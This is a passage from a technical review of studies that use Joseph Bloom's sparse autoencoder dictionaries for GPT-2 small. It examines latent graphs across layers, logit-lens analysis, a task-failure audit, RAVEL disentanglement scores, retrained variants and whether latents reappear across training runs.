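A latent that seems to disappear might still be in the stream if the next layer's dictionary fails to represent it, in which case it would show up in that dictionary's reconstruction error. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took the next layer's error vector for each token where a latent was clearly active and measured its component along that latent's direction. For latents that had disappeared, this component did not grow with the latent's activation. They concluded that these features probably no longer exist in the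 next layer, perhaps because they had split or merged.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The next dictionary could still reconstruct the old direction using different latents. A block only adds to the stream, so anything present in layer 5's input is still there in layer 6's input unless block 5 writes something that cancels it. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 small erases half of its features at every block. More probably, each dictionary divides up much the same content differently, and the turnover comes largely from training the twelve dictionaries separately.

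The graph's links are more convincing than its missing links. Some links look like logical AND or OR. A layer 2 latent for mentions of Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents also fire, one labelled as countries of the Baltic region and the other as place names, especially in Estonia. Either of two layer 0 latents is enough to activate a layer 1 latent for the word "Life". Other links run from a general latent to a more specific one. For example, a layer 5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, and a related one in layer 7 responds to "Special" in law enforcement titles.

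These are still correlations. When Balcells and colleagues switched off an earlier latent, keeping the reconstruction error in place, the later latent changed more in strongly linked pairs, but the relationship was weak. Their method can also miss a cause. If either of two earlier latents is enough to switch on a later one, removing only one of them has no effect.

The graph also helps identify bad labels. If two latents in neighbouring layers fire almost identically but have unrelated labels, at least one label is probably wrong.

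| Latent | GPT-3.5's label | What it responds to | Correlation with its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, 60 | padding or cushioning | the words "pad" and "pads" | 0.991 |
| Layer 0, 134 | a geographical location | the fragment "ria" | 0.992 |
| Layer 3, 7661 | names followed by a country or position | the fragment "aur" | 0.998 |

This check takes little extra work once the correlations have been computed, but it needs dictionaries for neighbouring layers, which Bloom's release provides. The study used passages of the length the dictionaries require.

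### The words a latent promotes

Most labels describe the text on which a latent fires. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (March 2024), Bloom and Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia studied how a latent affects the model's prediction of the next token. They multiplied each layer 8 latent's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 small uses to turn its final stream vector into predictions. The result is one number for each of the 50,257 tokens, measuring how much the latent directly raises or lowers that token's score. The calculation leaves out any effect the latent has through blocks 8 to 11.

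For most latents, the numbers form a bell curve with a few outliers, and the tokens with the highest values are often related. For example, latent 6649 promotes words about statistics. Bloom and Lin used the spread, lopsidedness and tail heaviness of the distributions to find latents with unusual ones, and described four kinds.

- Partition latents raise roughly half of the vocabulary and lower the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.
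- Suppression latents mainly push a set of tokens down.
- Prediction latents raise a recognisable class, such as digits or verbs of one form.
- Local context latents raise a handful of tokens strongly, for example those that close an open bracket or quotation.

Latent 4467 promotes tokens that don't start with a space, which is useful when the model is partway through a word. Its ordinary example page doesn't make this clear, but splitting the vocabulary by whether a token starts with a space shows it at once.

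Bloom and Lin also borrowed a test that biologists use to check whether a set of genes, taken together, responds to a treatment. They ranked all tokens by how much a latent promotes them, then went down the ranking, adding to a running total for each token in a chosen set and subtracting for each token outside it. The total peaks high if the set's tokens cluster near the top and stays near zero if they are evenly mixed with the others. For example, with three tokens in the set and three outside it, each step is one third, so the order in, in, out, in, out, out peaks at two thirds. They ran this test on the 5,000 most lopsided latents, with sets such as all-capital tokens, past-tense verbs and the 300 most common American boys' and girls' names.

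The results corrected some first impressions. Latent 89's page, for example, suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters, but the test showed that it promotes all-capital tokens in general. Latent 5382 had the highest score, for verbs ending in "-ing". Its only outliers were words like "Viking" and "String", which the tagging software had wrongly listed as verbs.

Latent 2896 stood out for boys' names, but it fires mostly on punctuation after "he" or "his". It promotes "Mr" and suppresses words related to women. Latent 18206 promotes girls' names and fires most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole".

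GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, which makes results like the last one hard to interpret. A latent that only records that the current token is "Carol" will point roughly along the vector for "Carol", so it will seem to promote "Carol" as the next word. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* acknowledges this problem and gives no counts for the four kinds. Bloom and Lin also skipped significance tests, which they thought premature.

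The method needs no text, so the 128-token limit doesn't affect it. Layer 8 has no dead latents, but in layers 0 to 3 the same calculation would also produce distributions for thousands of them, even though they never affect the model. The partition pattern probably isn't specific to Bloom's dictionary, because an earlier study of GPT-2 models found individual neurons that divide the vocabulary in a similar way. However, which latents do this, and how many, depends on the dictionary.

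### Failures on the John-and-Mary task

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the 24,576 layer 8 latents to see whether any fire differently when GPT-2 small gets a John-and-Mary sentence wrong. They generated 300 sentences from 29 first names, 8 objects, 8 places and 4 sentence patterns, and the model got 239 right. They averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens of each sentence, then compared the averages for failures and successes, correcting for the number of tests.

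One hundred and forty-six latents passed. The strongest, latent 17491, was on average 56 times as active on failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* quotes its Neuronpedia labels, which are about cryptographic keys. Its link to failure came from one of the eight objects, "the keys". The latent fired on exactly 45 sentences, the same number that used that object. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 and on only 19 of the other 255.

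Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the sentence activated a concept of encryption, which then interfered with how the model identifies the right name. They tested this idea in three ways.

- They removed the latent's contribution from the stream at every token. The model then got 2 of the 45 sentences right instead of 3.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure. With the 100 strongest latents, it ranked a random failure above a random success 92.7% of the time. With the stream's own 768 numbers, it managed 92.9%.
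- They generated the sentences again with other random seeds. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences every time, but latent 17491 came top in only one run out of five.

The encryption interpretation was doubtful from the start, because it relies on the label. The tokens that latent 17491 promotes most include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". The audit treats them as cryptographic terms, but they are more plausibly the second halves of "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding". The latent probably responds to the word "key" in general, and encryption may be common in the texts that its labels describe. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that the labels may be wrong and advise checking the example texts.

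The design also made a latent of this kind likely to rank first. In a sentence ending "gave the keys to", the last three tokens include "keys", so averaging over them picks up latents for the object. The scoring also counts any answer other than the right name as a failure. An ordinary continuation of "the keys to" is "the", as in "the keys to the house", so many of the 42 failures may not involve confusing the two people.

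When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the "keys" sentences, only 5 latents still passed the test, and the remaining failures had no clear explanation. One latent, 10036, may reflect the known mechanism. It is labeled as relating to giving or offering, it was more active on successes, and its top tokens are words like "to" and "unto".

The fixed list let two people test 24,576 named candidates in under thirty seconds of computing. The finding about the word "keys" is about GPT-2 small itself and would hold without any dictionary. The choice of latent 17491, however, depends on this dictionary and on the random seed, because several latents respond almost equally strongly to the same sentences. Of the release's weak points, only its labels affected the audit, since the sentences were 15 to 25 tokens long and no latent at layer 8 is dead.

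### Grouping latents by their neighbouring words

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues tried to group some of the layer 6 latents automatically. For each latent, they collected the 30 most common tokens in 10-token windows around the places where it fired strongly, and linked any two that occurred together at least three times. They compared the resulting graphs using a method that repeatedly mixes each token's value with its neighbours' values, and sorted 2,048 latents into ten groups.

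To judge the groups, they labelled each latent by whether its tokens are mostly symbols, letters, numbers or a mixture. Purity is the share of latents that match the most common label in their group. They compared their graphs with two simpler ways of sorting latents, by their directions and by their token counts.

| Method | Purity, all groups | Purity, groups where letters dominate |
|---|---|---|
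| Graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Latent directions | 0.754 | 0 (no such group) |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs' overall purity is only 0.006 above the 0.754 that would come from putting all 2,048 latents into a single group. Sorting by direction scores no better than that baseline, because symbols are the most common label in all ten of its groups. Token counts, which ignore how words are connected, score 0.1 above it. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues shuffled the values attached to the tokens, purity rose slightly. They present the graphs as a complement to token counts, chiefly because the graphs separate out one group of letter-based latents that directions miss. But token counts also find such latents, and more cleanly.

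The choice of text raises a bigger doubt. The study used 78,749 tokens of generated text in 13 styles, including code, web addresses and short passages in four foreign languages, and kept latents that fired on at least 0.1% of them. In a robustness check with a 1% minimum, 2,013 of the 2,048 latents still qualified. Nearly the whole sample was therefore dense by Bloom's threshold, although in his training report he found no dense latents at layer 6 on ordinary web text. Repeated templates probably made ordinary latents fire far more often than usual. The many symbols in code and web addresses could also explain why three quarters of the latents count as symbolic. On this evidence, the groups describe how the dictionary responds to that text, and it isn't clear that they describe layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

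Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues exclude dead latents by requiring latents to fire, and they take labels from the tokens' characters, not from Neuronpedia. Their list of experimental settings, which they describe as complete, includes a random seed for every step but no passage length. Without that length, a reader can't rule out that some of the activations came from positions the dictionary never saw in training, which matters because layer 6 dictionaries deteriorate on longer texts.

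## Comparisons with neurons, other dictionaries and repeated training runs

Studies that browse Bloom's latents assume that a latent is a better unit of analysis than one of the stream's 768 raw numbers. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this assumption on the model's knowledge of cities in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Bloom's dictionaries scored below the raw numbers at both layers reported in detail, and below every alternative at layer 1. There is good reason to doubt these scores, though, because the activations in the test probably didn't match the ones Bloom trained on.

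### Moving a city to another country

The test comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of related facts that a model might store together, such as a city's country and continent. GPT-2 small is weak at such questions, so each prompt began with five worked examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". Chaudhary and Geiger dropped the cities whose country or continent the model still got wrong and those whose names take more than one token, which left forty cities.

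For example, the model reads a prompt about Tokyo, and the experimenter records the latents on the city's name. The model then reads the same prompt about Paris, but with some of the latents on "Paris" set to their Tokyo values. If those latents encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Changing latents that encode only the continent should make it place Paris in Asia but still in France. Forty cities give 1,600 ordered pairs, and testing each pair for both country and continent makes 3,200 interventions. Chaudhary and Geiger used 70% of them for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test.

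A learned mask chooses which latents to swap. Each latent has a trainable number $m$, and its new activation is

$$f = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\,f_{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T)\,f_{\text{Tokyo}},$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature $T$ falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. With $m = 1$, the mixture is 52% Tokyo at the start and more than 99.99% Tokyo at the end. Every latent is therefore eventually either swapped or left alone.

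The baseline applies the same kind of mask to "neurons", which here means the 768 coordinates of the stream. Chaudhary and Geiger used distributed alignment search as a ceiling. This supervised method learns a rotation of the stream from the right answers, so it can be used to search for the country along any direction. The table shows the accuracies when the target was the country, and the score is their average.

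| | Layer 1: country moved | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: country moved | Layer 5: continent kept | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ceiling | 94 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| Raw coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK dictionary | 95 | 51 | 73 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Bloom's dictionary | 49 | 36 | 43 | 79 | 48 | 64 |
| Apollo's two dictionaries | 84, 86 | 24, 33 | 54, 59 | 66, 66 | 22, 22 | 44, 44 |

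When the target was the continent, Bloom's dictionaries scored 45 at layer 1 and 62 at layer 5. The raw coordinates scored 72 at both layers, and the ceiling was 96.

### A baseline that separates nothing

A score of about 72 is roughly what a method would get without separating the two facts at all. Swapping the whole vector always moves Paris to Japan, but it gets the continent right only when the two cities share one. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, the score is about 73. For the continent target, changing nothing gives the same score, because the country always stays right.

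The raw-coordinate masks at layer 1 come close to doing this. They swapped 89% of the coordinates to move the country and only 12% to move the continent. Their accuracies also fit, at 96 and 46 in one direction and 97 and 48 in the other. OpenAI's dictionary has almost the same pair of accuracies at layer 1, so its tie with the baseline doesn't show that its latents separate countries from continents. Only the supervised method clearly separated them, and it had the advantage of training on the task itself, with pairs drawn from the same 40 cities as the test.

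Bloom's dictionary falls below this no-skill level because its reconstructions lose the facts. At layer 5, it keeps the continent about as often as the raw coordinates do (48% against 49%), and nearly all of the shortfall is in the country column. Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the city's vector with its reconstruction without swapping anything. The model then answered 77% of the country questions correctly, close to the 79% in the swapping test. At layer 1, the same replacement let the model answer 56% of country questions and 47% of continent questions correctly, against 95% on both with OpenAI's dictionary. The scores therefore mostly measure reconstruction damage. Adding the reconstruction error back after the swap would probably have removed much of this damage and tested the latents more directly.

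In the reconstruction test, the model's knowledge fell to 1% with one of the Apollo dictionaries at layer 1. That figure is hard to believe, because swapping latents in the same dictionary changed the country correctly 86% of the time.

### Did the activations match?

Bloom's dictionary N reads the stream entering block N, but Chaudhary and Geiger describe their activations as coming after each block. Their layer 11 results support that description. No dictionary did any harm at that layer, even though Bloom's squared error was 175 times OpenAI's. Damage to the city's vector can reach the end of the sentence only through attention in a later block, and block 11 is the last.

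OpenAI trained its dictionaries on the stream after each block, so they fit this set-up directly. In Bloom's release, the dictionary for layer 2 is the one that matches the output of block 1. Chaudhary and Geiger don't say which one they loaded, and the evidence is mixed. They list the Apollo dictionaries, which read the stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10, as layers 1, 5 and 9, so they shifted those numbers correctly. But they also give results for Bloom's dictionaries at all twelve layers, while the twelve in the release cover only the outputs of blocks 0 to 10. Matching dictionaries to blocks by number would give twelve results, but each would use a dictionary trained on the stream one block too early.

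The table shows the squared error of the reconstructions and the share of country questions that the model still got right.

| Layer | Bloom: error | OpenAI: error | Bloom: knowledge kept | OpenAI: knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 103 | 94% | 96% |
| 1 | 551 | 152 | 56% | 95% |
| 3 | 876 | 330 | 71% | 92% |
| 5 | 937 | 644 | 77% | 88% |
| 7 | 4,641 | 1,219 | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | 19,557 | 1,728 | 86% | 86% |
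| 9 | 27,878 | 2,305 | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 532,813 | 3,297 | 23% | 97% |
| 11 | 846,887 | 4,834 | 100% | 100% |

An off-by-one layer mistake doesn't easily explain the later rows. The unexplained variance less than doubled when Dorrell applied the layer 8 dictionary one layer late, but here Bloom's error is 11 times OpenAI's at layer 8 and about 160 times at layer 10.

A mismatch in the model's weights could be part of the cause. Chaudhary and Geiger ran GPT-2 small through nnsight, a library that normally loads the original weights, whereas Bloom's dictionaries are probably meant for weights processed by TransformerLens. The processing removes the average of each vector's 768 numbers, which the model ignores, so a mismatch could cause a very large error that does little harm. OpenAI's dictionaries subtract that average themselves, so a mismatch wouldn't affect them. This would fit the results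 at layer 7, where Bloom's dictionary has a far larger error than OpenAI's but preserves more of the model's knowledge. At layer 8, the model does equally well with either dictionary on country questions, but worse with Bloom's on continent questions (76% right against 90%). The weights alone don't explain the collapse at layer 10, and Chaudhary and Geiger don't report which weights they used.

If either mismatch occurred, the Bloom rows show how the dictionaries perform outside their training conditions. They would probably understate the release's quality and can't be used to rank it against OpenAI's. A fair rerun would use the layer 2 dictionary for the output of block 1, compare both sets of weights and add the reconstruction error back. Neither mismatch would affect the results for the raw coordinates and the supervised method.

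Bloom's dictionaries might still do no better than the baseline in a rerun, since OpenAI's dictionaries kept 95% of the model's knowledge at layer 1 and still didn't separate the two facts. Noroozi and colleagues cite two broader benchmarks from 2025 with similar results. In one, sparse-autoencoder latents did not consistently help locate the variables a model computes with. In the other, simple methods were highly competitive at detecting and steering concepts.

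### Retraining the layer 6 dictionary

Two papers from 2026 use the release as the standard to beat. Yin and Yu (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, start from Bloom's layer 6 dictionary, copy its weights, and replace ReLU with a trainable curve. If $h$ is a latent's score before ReLU, its activation becomes

$$\phi(h) = C_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P(h/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(h/C_{\text{in}})},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degree 9 and 8. All latents share one curve, so the change adds 20 numbers to a dictionary of nearly 38 million. The curve starts out reproducing ReLU exactly, and training then adjusts it together with all the dictionary's weights. An extra term in the loss holds the number of active latents near its original value.

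Yin and Yu did the same with OpenAI's dictionary for the stream after block 6.

| | Active latents | Squared error (×100) | Rise in loss | KL divergence | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's layer 6 dictionary | 51 | 21.42 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 100% |
| After retraining | 52 | 20.78 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 92% |
| OpenAI's dictionary | 32 | 29.44 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 100% |
| After retraining | 32 | 26.70 | 0.096 | 0.117 | 99% |

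In the first row, Yin and Yu's evaluation gives nearly the same figures that Bloom reported for layer 6, about 50 active latents and a rise of 0.14 nats.

Retraining cut the loss increase by 29% but the squared error by only 3%. This is plausible because errors of the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts depending on their direction. On Pythia-160M, the learned curve developed a jump near zero, so a latent is either off or substantially active. This corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

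On Pythia-160M, Yin and Yu also separated the effect of the new curve from that of extra training. Extra training with the curve frozen lowered the squared error of one L1 dictionary from 2.60 to 2.54, while training the curve as well lowered it to 1.69. They did not run this control on GPT-2 small, where squared error fell far less, so extra training could account for a larger share of the improvement there.

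The improved dictionary also differs somewhat from Bloom's. About 2,000 of its latents stopped firing on the evaluation text, and training could have changed the directions of the rest. Anyone who wants to use Neuronpedia's pages with it would first need to check that the latents still respond to the same things. Yin and Yu tested only on Pythia-160M whether retraining preserves useful information, and classifiers built on the latents were as accurate as before (93.71% against 93.69%). They don't claim that the latents become easier to interpret.

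### A new design against the layer 7 dictionary

Noroozi and colleagues trained a new dictionary to compare with Bloom's layer 7 one. They used the same hook and the same number of latents, 24,576, and set 64 active latents per token. Their dictionary passes the activation vector through a learned linear map and scores each latent by how well the result lines up with that latent's direction. It then keeps the 64 highest scores and rebuilds the vector from the same directions. In Bloom's dictionary, each latent has separate encoder weights and its own bias, so a latent can score high because its weights are large, even if it doesn't match the input especially well.

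They compared the dictionaries by sparse probing. For a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, a researcher averages each latent's activation over the text, picks the few latents that differ most between the two classes, and trains a simple classifier on those alone. High accuracy means a few latents capture the distinction. The new design did better than Bloom's dictionary on the 36 tasks of SAEBench, but its gains on the 113 tasks of SAE Probes were marginal.

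Several things besides the design could have produced the difference. Noroozi and colleagues trained on the Pile, which includes program code and European Parliament proceedings, and SAEBench has tasks on both. Bloom trained on OpenWebText, but used about ten times as much text, 300 million tokens against 28.7 million.

### What beating a 2024 L1 dictionary shows

The release is a convenient baseline because anyone can load the same weights, and others' measurements agree with its layer 6 figures. A paper that improves on it shows that the new method is better than a widely used dictionary, but not that the method is better than ReLU with an L1 penalty in general. Bloom's recipe had a fixed learning rate, ghost gradients that didn't work and a single L1 coefficient for all layers. A fair comparison would also measure how reconstruction changes with sparsity for both designs, but the release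 has only one sparsity level per layer.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison by training seven methods under the same conditions on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. It reports SAE Probes results for dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active per token, measured as the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| | Best single latent | Best five latents |
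|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On this measure, the old design performs almost as well as newer ones when trained on the same data with the same budget. If another dictionary scored much higher than Bloom's on a probing test, the training recipe or text would therefore probably explain part of the lead. These results are for a different layer and half as many latents, and probing is only one use of a dictionary.

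### Would a second run find the same latents?

Every study of the release depends on a single training run per layer. Bloom had called for repeated runs, as in DNA sequencing. He added, in the comments under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, that once such runs agreed, researchers should raise their standards for how well the model performs on reconstructions. The companion layer 8 run with the same number of latents isn't a clean repeat, because its latents are noticeably sparser.

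Choi and colleagues provide the closest published substitute. For GPT-2 small, they trained each method on 500 million tokens of web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. They used 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, with about 32, 64 and 128 active per token, and trained every combination with three random seeds.

To compare two runs, they paired the latents one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They then calculated the average cosine similarity of the paired directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the average correlation between the paired latents' activations. These are the results for GPT-2 small, averaged over the nine combinations of width and sparsity.

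| | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | | 0.75 |
| TopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.88 | 0.82 |

For ReLU, the similarity of directions averages 0.74 across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models.

These scores are far above chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a similarity near 0, and even the best match among thousands would reach only about 0.15. But the average could be 0.77 even if a quarter of the latents had no real counterpart in the other run. This would happen if those latents had a similarity of 0.17 and the others had near-copies with a similarity of 0.97. This is only an illustration, since real dictionaries also have intermediate cases.

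Duplicates can also inflate the score, because when several latents in a dictionary point in almost the same direction, each is easy to pair with another latent. Choi and colleagues found many duplicates in ReLU dictionaries and counted 94% of ReLU latents as neither dead nor duplicated across the four models.

### From 12,288 latents to 24,576

These results don't carry over directly to Bloom's dictionaries, which have twice as many latents as the largest that Choi and colleagues trained. ReLU's activation score also varied much more across widths and sparsity levels than TopK's, with a standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 0.03. ReLU's average of 0.75 therefore doesn't reliably predict the score at any one setting, especially one outside the tested range.

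Their experiments on artificial data suggest that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. They built activations from a known list of directions, about 60 active at a time, and measured how closely a ReLU dictionary of the same size recovered the list. All directions were equally common in one version, while in the other a few were very common and most were rare, as in natural text.

| Directions in the true list | Recovery, equally common | Recovery, very uneven |
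|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

In these experiments, the dictionaries that recovered the list best also agreed best between runs (a correlation of 0.90 for directions). The falls to 0.37 and below are probably too steep to apply to GPT-2 small, where the activations of paired ReLU latents still correlate at 0.75 on average. Each artificial dictionary learned from only a million examples, and the true list in a language model isn't known.

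Judging from this evidence, a second run of Bloom's recipe would probably recover most of the common latents and a smaller share of the rare ones.

Choi and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. As dictionaries grow, the number of latents that appear in every run rises more slowly for most existing methods than for theirs, and sometimes levels off. Where it levels off, doubling the width again would add mostly latents that differ from run to run.

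Choi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the encoder, which has to find each token's latents in one pass. Their method replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best sparse combination of directions for each token. It then recomputes the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty before updating the directions. It also penalises latents that fire together and point nearly the same way. They also tested the search on artificial data with a finished ReLU dictionary. With 3,072 equally common directions, it raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17 because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

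Agreement between runs is also limited as evidence, because repeated runs share the same method. Two runs of Bloom's recipe would use the same L1 penalty, web text and 128-token passages, so they could agree on a latent that reflects one of those choices. Different methods produce different latents even when repeated runs of each method agree. In Pythia-160M, one ReLU latent for baseball corresponds to seven latents in Choi and colleagues' dictionary, for things like team names, pitching and field positions.

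Users of the release can therefore claim more safely that GPT-2 small represents baseball than that it has exactly one latent for baseball. Each dictionary took Bloom about three hours and less than $2 to train, so this could be tested directly and cheaply by retraining one layer's dictionary with Bloom's original code and a new random seed, then checking which of the original 24,576 latents reappear.
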